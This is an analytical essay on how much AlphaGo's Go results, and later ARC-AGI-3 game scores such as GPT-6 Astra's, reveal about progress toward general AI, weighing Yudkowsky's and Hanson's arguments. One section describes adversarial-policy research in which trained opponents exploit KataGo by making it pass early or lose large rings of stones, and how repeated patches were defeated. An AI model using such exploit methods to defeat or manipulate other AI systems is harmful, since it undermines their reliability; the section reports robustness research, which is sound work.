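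Games against people are a better check. Master, the version from January 2017, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. If its chance of winning each game had been below 95%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 60. A 95% chance corresponds to a lead of just over 500 points, so if its opponents averaged about 3,500, Master was at least around 4,000. DeepMind rated it 4,858. At 4,000, it would have been a little over 10 years of progress above Crazy Stone, or about 5 years ahead of the trend counting from 2012. The true lead was probably larger, because a perfect score sets no upper limit. But almost all of these games gave the players only 20 or 30 seconds a move late on, which suits a computer, so even 4,000 may be somewhat high as a minimum.

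### Stones or Elo

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in handicap stones because Elo was the obvious measure. He said that someone who recalculates old results in handicaps might have tried different measures until they found a "hindsightful metric" that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that programs had really been at 5 dan, since they might have earned the rank under narrow conditions such as fast games. He considered the jump from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years enormous.

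Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference, equal to one stone among strong amateurs, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano also said that the graph he had posted dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's first match. Grace's report, which he had linked for the one-stone rate, is from 2013. The trend was therefore not drawn in hindsight. The concern about units was still useful, because switching to Elo moved Christiano's estimate from 5 years to about 10.

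Progress at the top looks smaller in handicap stones than in Elo points. In May 2017, DeepMind said that the version that beat Lee could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger again. The first gap is 595 points, or about 200 a stone, and the second is 1,119 points, or about 370 a stone. Counting each gap as three stones would put AlphaGo Zero about 13 stones above Crazy Stone instead of 14, and would reduce the lead over the trend by about a year and a half.

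Yudkowsky's doubt about the 5-dan rank has less support. The rank comes from many games against ordinary players on KGS. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, describe a program they built at Facebook that held a stable 5-dan rank on KGS. They considered it level with Zen and Crazy Stone.

### Adjusting for hardware

A program can also be above trend because its makers spent more than anyone had before. Brundage argued in March 2016 that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much it showed about algorithms. DeepMind had tested the effect of hardware by running the same program on different numbers of processors, with two seconds per move.

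| Setup | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Several machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Several machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Several machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Several machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that Crazy Stone used no GPUs (graphics chips that run neural networks quickly) and slightly fewer CPUs (ordinary processors) than the smallest AlphaGo. He had found no other Go program running on more than about 36 CPUs. He thought the AlphaGo version with one GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its rating was about 250 points, or one stone, above Crazy Stone's.

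More than half of the range in this table comes from adding a second GPU, which gained 557 points. Going from 2 GPUs to 280 gained another 430. A single GPU probably couldn't run the neural networks fast enough to keep up with the search, so the one-GPU version is a poor measure of AlphaGo on ordinary hardware. With two GPUs, which a hobbyist could afford, AlphaGo was already three and a half stones above Crazy Stone.

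The cluster explains only about one stone of AlphaGo's 5.3-stone lead over Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs and was 250 Elo points stronger than the best single-machine version, so Christiano deducted one stone. That leaves a lead of a little over 4 stones.

Hardware was more useful for predicting the Lee match. The day before it, Brundage extended the scaling trend from two seconds a move to about five minutes and got a rating near 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He also expected algorithmic improvements and thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. Anyone with the 2016 paper could have made the same projection, which is another reason to think most of the surprise was in the Fan Hui result.

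The blogger srconstantin reviewed the same data and concluded that deep learning was not clearly a discontinuous advance in Go, because exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. That fairly describes the scaling study, but the study compares AlphaGo with itself, so its slope can't show how far AlphaGo was ahead of other programs on the same machine.

Thompson and colleagues compared different programs and found that ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points on their scale. Computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength, and the typical program was about 400 points from the fitted line. The 246-point figure would be a poor basis for subtracting the effect of hardware from AlphaGo's lead, because computers and algorithms improved over the same years and the figure probably reflects some of both.

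### Rivals, data and effort

Other people were also adding neural networks to Go programs in 2015. Tian and Zhu's darkforest learned to predict the next three moves instead of only the next one, and training took about two weeks on four GPUs. Without any search, the best version held a stable 3-dan rank on KGS and won 72.6% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 simulations a move. The best earlier network had won 11%. AlphaGo's self-play network, also without search, won 85% against Pachi running the same number of simulations. In Elo terms, 72.6% is a lead of about 170 points over Pachi and 85% is about 300, a difference of a little over half a stone. Two researchers had therefore come close to DeepMind's move-picking network at nearly the same time.

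The complete programs were much further apart. With search, darkforest was level with Crazy Stone, while AlphaGo on one machine was about four stones stronger. Hardware can't easily explain this, because Brundage reports that the largest darkforest used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo's best single machine, though fewer CPUs. Most of the gap must have come from the parts that darkforest lacked, above all the value network, and from the engineering that combined the networks with search.

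Zen was catching up as well. In January 2016 an experimental version, Zen19X, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because it had started to use neural networks. If 7 dan was two stones above Crazy Stone, the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo was about three stones ahead of its closest rival, or about two after the deduction for its cluster. This makes DeepMind's lead over the field smaller but doesn't bring AlphaGo closer to the long-run trend, because a program at 5 dan in 2012 that gained a stone a year would have passed 7 dan by 2016.

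The adjustment for data is small. Brundage thought the large set of KGS games might have helped AlphaGo, and said nobody could tell how much until DeepMind trained a program by self-play alone. But Tian and Zhu trained on about 170,000 public games from the same server and found that a smaller collection of professional games worked at least as well. Anyone could get this kind of data. AlphaGo Zero then became stronger than every earlier version without training on human games, so human games can't explain the strength AlphaGo reached by 2017.

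Effort is harder to measure. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, against one or two at Facebook. According to Grace, individuals or pairs had written most of the leading programs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and universities had written most of the others. Brundage compared AlphaGo's scale to Deep Blue's and argued that people should expect progress on a problem when a large team of experts works on it. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari video game program to Go.

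Nobody knows how many stones 15 extra people are worth, so this adjustment can't be included in the sum. It could explain all of the lead that remains after adjusting for hardware, or much less. Whether it should make AlphaGo weaker evidence also depends on whether general AI will be as neglected beforehand as Go was.

### Beating a champion and the strength reached by 2017

AlphaGo's lead over the trend can be measured by how early a program beat the best players, or by how strong DeepMind's programs had become by the time it stopped developing them. The table uses Christiano's rate of 200 points a year for both measures.

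| | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating needed or reached | about 3,500 | 5,185 |
| Points above Crazy Stone | about 1,570 | about 3,260 |
| Years of progress | 8 | 16 |
| Years ahead, counting from 2012 | 4 | 11 |
| Years ahead, counting from 2015 | 7 | 14 |
| After taking off 2 years for match hardware | 2 to 5 | 9 to 12 |

The left-hand column is consistent with Brundage, who accepted that AlphaGo's reported performance might have been a few years ahead of schedule. A lead of two to five years is easy to explain when a company puts a large team and a computing cluster on a problem that mostly individuals had worked on. The right-hand column still needs a deduction for self-play ratings, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to several years. Christiano's 10 years fits within that column's range.

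The answers differ because AlphaGo kept improving after it passed Lee's level. Between October 2015 and October 2017 it gained about 2,000 points, or roughly 1,000 a year, five times the earlier rate. The date of the win over the champion reflects only the progress up to that point. If Lee had been 1,000 points stronger, the first win would have come less than a year later, but about 8 years ahead of the trend instead of 4.

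Match hardware explains even less of the later gains, since AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine. The computing power used in training may explain more. OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Its figure for AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Large training runs between 2014 and 2016 had used between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aims only to be correct within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would still leave AlphaGo Zero far above those earlier runs.

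No one had trained a Go program at that scale before, so no earlier trend shows how many rating points the extra computing power should have added. If it accounts for most of the gain, AlphaGo Zero is an example of what happens when a rich company suddenly spends far more on a problem. If it accounts for only some, the rest came from the new training method. We can't separate the two effects using the ratings, because the method and the computing power were introduced together.

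The size of the jump also depends on whether the whole project counts as one. At 200 points a year, the Fan Hui version was 6 years of progress ahead of Crazy Stone, the Lee version added 3 years, Master added between 5 and 6, and AlphaGo Zero added less than 2. Each step was less than a decade of progress, but together they were 16 years, and the same laboratory made all of them within about two years. The total is the relevant figure for whether one project can pull far ahead of everyone else, and the separate steps are relevant to whether a single new idea can do it.

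## What winning a game shows about general ability

AlphaGo's lead over the trend measures how surprising it was. How much that surprise should change a forecast of general AI depends on whether skill at Go goes together with ability at other things. We assume it does in people, because nobody is born knowing Go, so a strong player must be good at learning and could probably have learned something else instead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) pointed out that this reasoning fails for machines. People use planning, memory and study to play chess, but a program can win by shortcuts that use none of these in a general form. Someone with general ability can learn chess, but Chollet saw no clear path from playing chess to general ability.

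### The properties that make Go easy

Go is hard for people, but four of its properties suit a program that learns by playing. Most work lacks at least some of these properties.

| Property | Go | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known rules | They fit on a page and never change | Many are unwritten, and other people change them |
| Full information | Both players see the whole board | Customers, colleagues and rivals know things the worker doesn't |
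| Perfect simulator | A program can play millions of exact games cheaply | Nobody can replay a negotiation a thousand times |
| Clear score | Every game ends with a winner | Results come late, and people disagree about how good they are |

The 2018 essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* has a longer list of such properties. Its author thought that the number of possible moves was the only hard thing about Go, and that predictions of imminent AGI based on AlphaGo alone could safely be dismissed. The author gave Dota 2, a video game for two teams, as an example of a slightly harder problem that was still far out of reach.

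By 2019 OpenAI Five had beaten top human players at Dota 2, after 45,000 years' worth of practice, according to Chollet. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Still, Dota hides much of the map from each team and runs in real time, so full information can't be the property that matters most to whether a program can win. Like Go, Dota has a simulator that programmers can run as often as they like and a clear winner at the end.

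The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to build tests for AI, makes a similar argument about recent AI systems in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and the field provides an exact way to check answers. Programming often does, because a computer can run tests on the code. A Go win is therefore better evidence about AI's ability in programming than in teaching or management.

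### General methods and general systems

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, contrasted AlphaGo's general-purpose techniques with Deep Blue's hand-built chess knowledge. Brundage thought the contrast was too simple, because two of AlphaGo's designers, David Silver and Aja Huang, drew on their extensive knowledge of computer Go when choosing its networks and training stages. But Brundage agreed that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, had worked on Atari games, robots and dialogue with little adjustment.

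Brundage described all this as progress on general methods for building narrow systems. A general method can produce a Go program, then be run again from the start to produce a chess program. A general system would play both games and use what it learned about Go to learn chess faster, which researchers call transfer learning. Better methods for building narrow systems don't necessarily bring general systems much closer. In 2016 Brundage thought that general systems had not yet reached a milestone comparable to AlphaGo.

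Brundage also named in advance two results that should raise people's opinion of how general the methods were: a program that reached AlphaGo's level by self-play alone, and superhuman play at other games using the same kinds of network. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both before the end of 2017. These results are good evidence about the method, and better than most because he named them beforehand. They are hardly evidence about general systems, though, because DeepMind trained a new network from random play for each game. To test transfer, the team would have had to train the chess network on shogi and see whether it learned faster than an untrained one.

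AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out what position each move leads to. MuZero, which DeepMind described in late 2019, instead learns to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as the likely winner, and uses those predictions in its search. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method also learned 57 Atari games. MuZero didn't need a perfect simulator for looking ahead, but it still practised on the real game for as long as its makers wanted, received exact scores, and needed a separate network for each game. The method was much more general than AlphaGo's, but each trained program was about as narrow as AlphaGo.

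In 2019 Chollet knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but there have been several since. DeepMind used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices in 2022 and to write proofs for competition mathematics problems in 2024. In both cases the researchers first turned the problem into something like a game, with exact rules and an automatic check on the result. The method transferred only to problems where people could recreate the conditions that had made it work for Go.

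### Skill that practice can buy

Chollet's main argument is that skill at a known task does not measure intelligence, because a developer can raise that skill as far as they like by building in knowledge, as the Deep Blue team did, or by supplying practice. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with the right action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given enough examples, it could play any given video game well, but those examples would not help it play the next one.

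Comparing AlphaGo Zero to a lookup table is a stretch. It saw under a billion positions in its first three days of training, and Go has about 10^172 possible ones, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another. Chollet would call this local generalisation, because every new position still comes from the same game. But he is right that AlphaGo Zero had far more practice than a human player gets. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would have played about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 45 times as many in those three days.

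Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its technical details, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where the system has to reach a set level of skill on each task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system and its developers had prepared for. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while practising. On this measure AlphaGo Zero does badly, because its experience was enormous and its makers knew exactly which game it would play.

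Nobody can calculate this for a person, since nobody knows how much evolution built in. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Solving the puzzles requires only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

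*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a more practical objection, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This objection became pressing when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, while *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the question of whether it showed that o3 was intelligent or that the puzzles were a poor measure of intelligence.

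ARC Prize now thinks that developers' models overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, until it has seen millions of puzzles. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours. Chollet designed the puzzles so that a model could not do well just by training on a large number of examples, but developers seem to have achieved high scores that way anyway.

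### How amateurs can beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, plays Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary trained only against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. An ordinary Go program assumes during its search that its opponent will play as it would, but the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

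The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team then prevented KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. The resulting adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, already a superhuman setting. With ten million positions a move, which takes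 over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Under the Elo formula, that win rate implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and the amateurs who beat the adversary should be rated higher still. But KataGo is much stronger than those amateurs, so a single rating scale can't describe all three.

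People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and by 2023 was winning more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on the KGS server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start that would let a professional beat any human or machine. Others have used the same method against several other leading programs.

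In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind, and the old adversary stopped winning. After more training against the new KataGo, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games. After the developers added that adversary's games to the training, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

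AlphaGo's wins are still real. KataGo plays at its rated strength against opponents who play normally, and the attack required a frozen copy of the program and millions of chances to find a weakness. Nobody can do that to a person, so we don't know whether people have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The attempts to repair KataGo are more informative. A person who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably see what had happened and watch for it in later games, whatever the shape of the ring. KataGo learned to handle the examples in its training and then lost to a variation on them. It plays Go better than any human but still seems to lack an idea that amateurs learn early, that a group of stones can run out of room. Anyone who assumed that a program this strong must understand the game as people do, and might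 therefore understand other things, has reason to lower their estimate of how much a Go win shows.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

Brundage said in 2016 that general systems had not yet had a milestone like AlphaGo. The best candidate so far is a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The large language models that took the test also write programs, answer questions and operate computers.

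Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. ARC Prize also tried to stop skill at one game from carrying over to another through repetition alone. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also checked that a million steps of random play could not beat any level after the first.

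A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, so trying everything earns a low score. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but this does not mean the average person gets a perfect score. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

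The best AI score when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March was 0.50%. The models tested by May did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

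The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all models and keeps only the notes they write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had argued in July that the test's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

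Human testers remembered their own thoughts, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, because ARC Prize tested them all under the same conditions. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, an older model, cleared every level. Much of the apparent jump in September may therefore reflect ability that earlier models already had but the Standard harness did not bring out.

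### Whether Astra's score shows general ability

OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web reports that OpenAI then declared the AGI era on the basis of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what the leading models can do, and found that with OpenAI's features it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

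Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, had made a broader objection before Astra appeared. His *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argued that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards abilities closer to superintelligence. However, a Physics Forums post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as writing that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he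 had recommended for years.

Unlike AlphaGo, Astra can also be checked on other tests. OpenAI's launch post gives results for Astra and its predecessor on dozens of them. A few are below, using the Standard harness scores for ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
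| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The jump in game performance came with large gains on two of the other tests and almost none on the last two, although both of those had plenty of room for improvement. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the broad index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Within days, the company rebuilt the index with harder tasks and Astra shared first place, so the earlier tie may have been due to the old index. Overall, skill at unfamiliar games seems to be loosely related to some other abilities of a general model.

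Scores on ARC Prize's three tests are not closely related either. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has 89% and 0.42%. The harness may account for some of this gap, but a high score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles did not predict success at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The strongest models quickly caught up with Astra. By mid-November 2026, the leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

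### What makes one game result stronger evidence

The results so far differ in ways that should affect how much anyone learns from them.

| | AlphaGo Zero at Go | MuZero at Go and Atari | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the makers know the games beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Only 25 public examples |
| Did the program get the rules for its search? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it practise the scored game? | 4.9 million games in three days | Long training on every game | Not the private games |
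| Can the same trained network do other work? | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most. If one network does many things, researchers can measure how its skill at games relates to its other abilities, which they could only argue about for AlphaGo. Practice is the next most important, because a system that does well the first time it plays a game did not get its skill from practicing that game. Someone who uses a correlation of 0.1 to update their AGI date after a Go win could reasonably use a higher one for Astra.

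It also matters whether anyone has tried to make the system fail. KataGo looked secure for years, until Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find its weaknesses. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't adapt to the player, so a perfect score there can't rule out a similar weakness.

A result also becomes weaker evidence as developers have more time to prepare for the test. ARC-AGI-3 still has a simulator and an exact score, so a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra was trained this way. By November, developers had had access to the public games for eight months, so GPT-6.2's 100% is probably weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's lower score on the Standard harness in September.

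## Whether a simple program that masters Go means general intelligence is simple

AlphaGo could only play Go, but Yudkowsky's argument didn't require more, because it was about how complicated intelligence is. People learn Go with the same brain they use for everything else, so if a fairly simple program can match the brain at Go, the rest of what the brain does may be fairly simple too. In that case, researchers may need only a few more ideas to build general AI.

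### The sign Yudkowsky had named

Yudkowsky made this argument on Facebook on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. People sometimes asked him for signs that general AI might be close, and he thought nonprofessionals took alarm too easily. He wrote that the Go win was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars.

AlphaGo's method alarmed him. Chess-style search does badly at Go. Human masters learn the game largely by intuition, and he thought they could do so because the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs a learning algorithm that works on many kinds of task. AlphaGo's neural networks seemed to do something similar. A single network design had also learned to play many old computer games, which he counted as an earlier real sign. He thought human intelligence was starting to look "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were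 touching on its foundations, though he did not claim that deep learning itself would lead all the way to general AI.

He also wrote that he had said beforehand, in private conversation, that a neural algorithm playing Go sharply above trend would be this sign. That makes the result better evidence than if he had picked Go after the match. But outsiders can't check a private conversation, and they don't know how many other signs he named that never appeared.

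The result also matched the sign less closely than he thought. He took DeepMind's paper to mean that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend. By DeepMind's ratings, the version that beat Fan Hui was at most about six years ahead, and its successors were not a decade ahead until 2017.

Yudkowsky's post suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in programming, to tasks people had thought impossibly hard for AI, though not to human level. Language models later wrote working programs from descriptions in plain English. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described AI's abilities in software engineering as advancing very rapidly, though he doubts that any one laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Yudkowsky was right about the ability, but it improved over several generations of models,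 not in the jump he had described.

### The objection from chess and checkers

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, soon replied that the argument would also apply to earlier game programs. When programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, people thought that searching huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that researchers only had to write better rules of thumb. Search hadn't yet worked at Go, but Go players don't use a different cortical algorithm from chess players, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning chess should have been a sign too. The same goes for the Go programs that reached strong amateur level with Monte Carlo tree search, since professionals don't have a different kind of brain from amateurs.

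The objection does defeat one step of the argument. A program can match people at a task without working the way they do, so we can learn little about a Go program from the fact that a general brain plays Go. But Yudkowsky had explicitly excluded Deep Blue, and another commenter pointed out that he cared more about AlphaGo's methods than its result. Those methods do differ from Deep Blue's.

| Program | Where its judgement of a position came from | Where else the method had worked by then |
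|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A formula that people wrote | Other games for which people could write a formula |
| Monte Carlo Go programs, from 2006 | Many partly random playouts | Other games and some planning problems |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Networks trained on examples and self-play | Image recognition, speech recognition, Atari games |

A method that already works on pictures and speech is more likely to have something general in it than one that needs a hand-written formula for each game. Later developments support this. Researchers have used neural networks for translation, predicting protein shapes and conversation, and nobody developed any of these applications from Deep Blue's design.

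TD-Gammon is a harder case for Yudkowsky. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained this neural network in the early 1990s by having it play backgammon against itself, and it learned to play about as well as the best people. Strong backgammon players rely on intuition too, so by Yudkowsky's criteria TD-Gammon looks like a sign that general AI was close, yet that was more than thirty years ago. He could answer that the same method did not work at chess or Go at the time. But TD-Gammon has a lot in common with AlphaGo Zero, and much of the difference between them is computing power.

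TD-Gammon may therefore have been good evidence that intelligence is simple but nearly useless for predicting when general AI would arrive, because a simple method is still a long way off if it needs a million times more computing power than anyone has. Yudkowsky's post conflated the two questions. It ended with a jab at people who had concluded in 2005 that they could wait until 2050 to start worrying about AI, but simplicity alone can't show that they were wrong.

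### What AlphaGo Zero did without

In October 2017 Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to make the same case against Hanson. In their debate, "architecture" meant the basic design of a mind, and "content" meant the knowledge and skill it had accumulated. Hanson thought content mattered far more. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, Hanson once imagined giving some people a better mental architecture and leaving them in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of its vast store of culture. When Yudkowsky argued that humans had beaten chimpanzees through better architecture, Hanson replied that this looked like a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture at all.

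Yudkowsky emphasised that AlphaGo Zero used none of the culture around Go, including the joseki (standard sequences of moves in the corners), the tactics that players had developed over centuries, and everything experts teach children. It still played better than the programs that had learned from human games. He thought this confirmed what he had told Hanson, that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap".

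One commenter tried to estimate how inefficient human learning of Go had been. If 120 million people have played Go seriously and each played 44,000 games, humanity has played about 5 trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, about a million times fewer. Others objected that people improve mostly by solving problems and discussing games, so the number of games means little.

The answer also depends on whether you compare AlphaGo Zero with one person or with humanity. It played about 45 times as many games as a busy professional plays in a lifetime, so it needed more games to learn than a person does. But Yudkowsky was arguing about what a civilisation accumulates, so the comparison with humanity is the relevant one. If only 5,000 professionals ever added to what people know about Go, and each played 110,000 games, then humanity used about 110 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero.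 That is a large advantage for AlphaGo Zero, but much smaller than a factor of a million.

Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed system whose rules contain everything a player needs to know, whereas most facts about the world can be learned only by looking. He thought this reply would commit Hanson's side to a new assumption, that the world holds a great deal of information AI can't absorb quickly, even though people absorb it from one another. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world would end if it were false, and he asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

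Two replies under Yudkowsky's essay supported Hanson. One said that a general AI, unlike a Go program, would have to learn most of what it knew from human testimony, just as somebody who has never been to China knows about it only from other people. This turned out to be a good description of how companies built the most general systems.

Peter McCluskey cited a finding from *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only at learning from others. McCluskey asked why the advantages of a better general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age. But the ability to learn from others is also part of how a brain works, and Yudkowsky had already said that people use their brain architecture to learn from each other. The finding supports Hanson on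 what people gain from culture, but it doesn't rule out large effects from a small change in design.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting that it would improve more slowly. He said this was because reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. That is possible, because a result that surprises both sides can still favour the side it surprised less. But Hanson did not think AlphaGo was much evidence for either side.

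### One more tool

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He wrote that AI had often improved quickly in narrow fields, but that average progress across all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

Hanson put AlphaGo Zero in a family of simple general tools that computer scientists had been collecting for decades. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a method for fitting a line to data, beats human judgement at many tasks and itself uses simpler tools such as matrix inversion. None of these tools had brought general AI close. Software engineers solve most problems with complex combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson expected people to find more simple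 tools, and he agreed that architecture matters a lot inside each one. But he thought simple tools would never be enough, so the team that found the last one would not race ahead of everyone. He also said neither view could easily be proven wrong.

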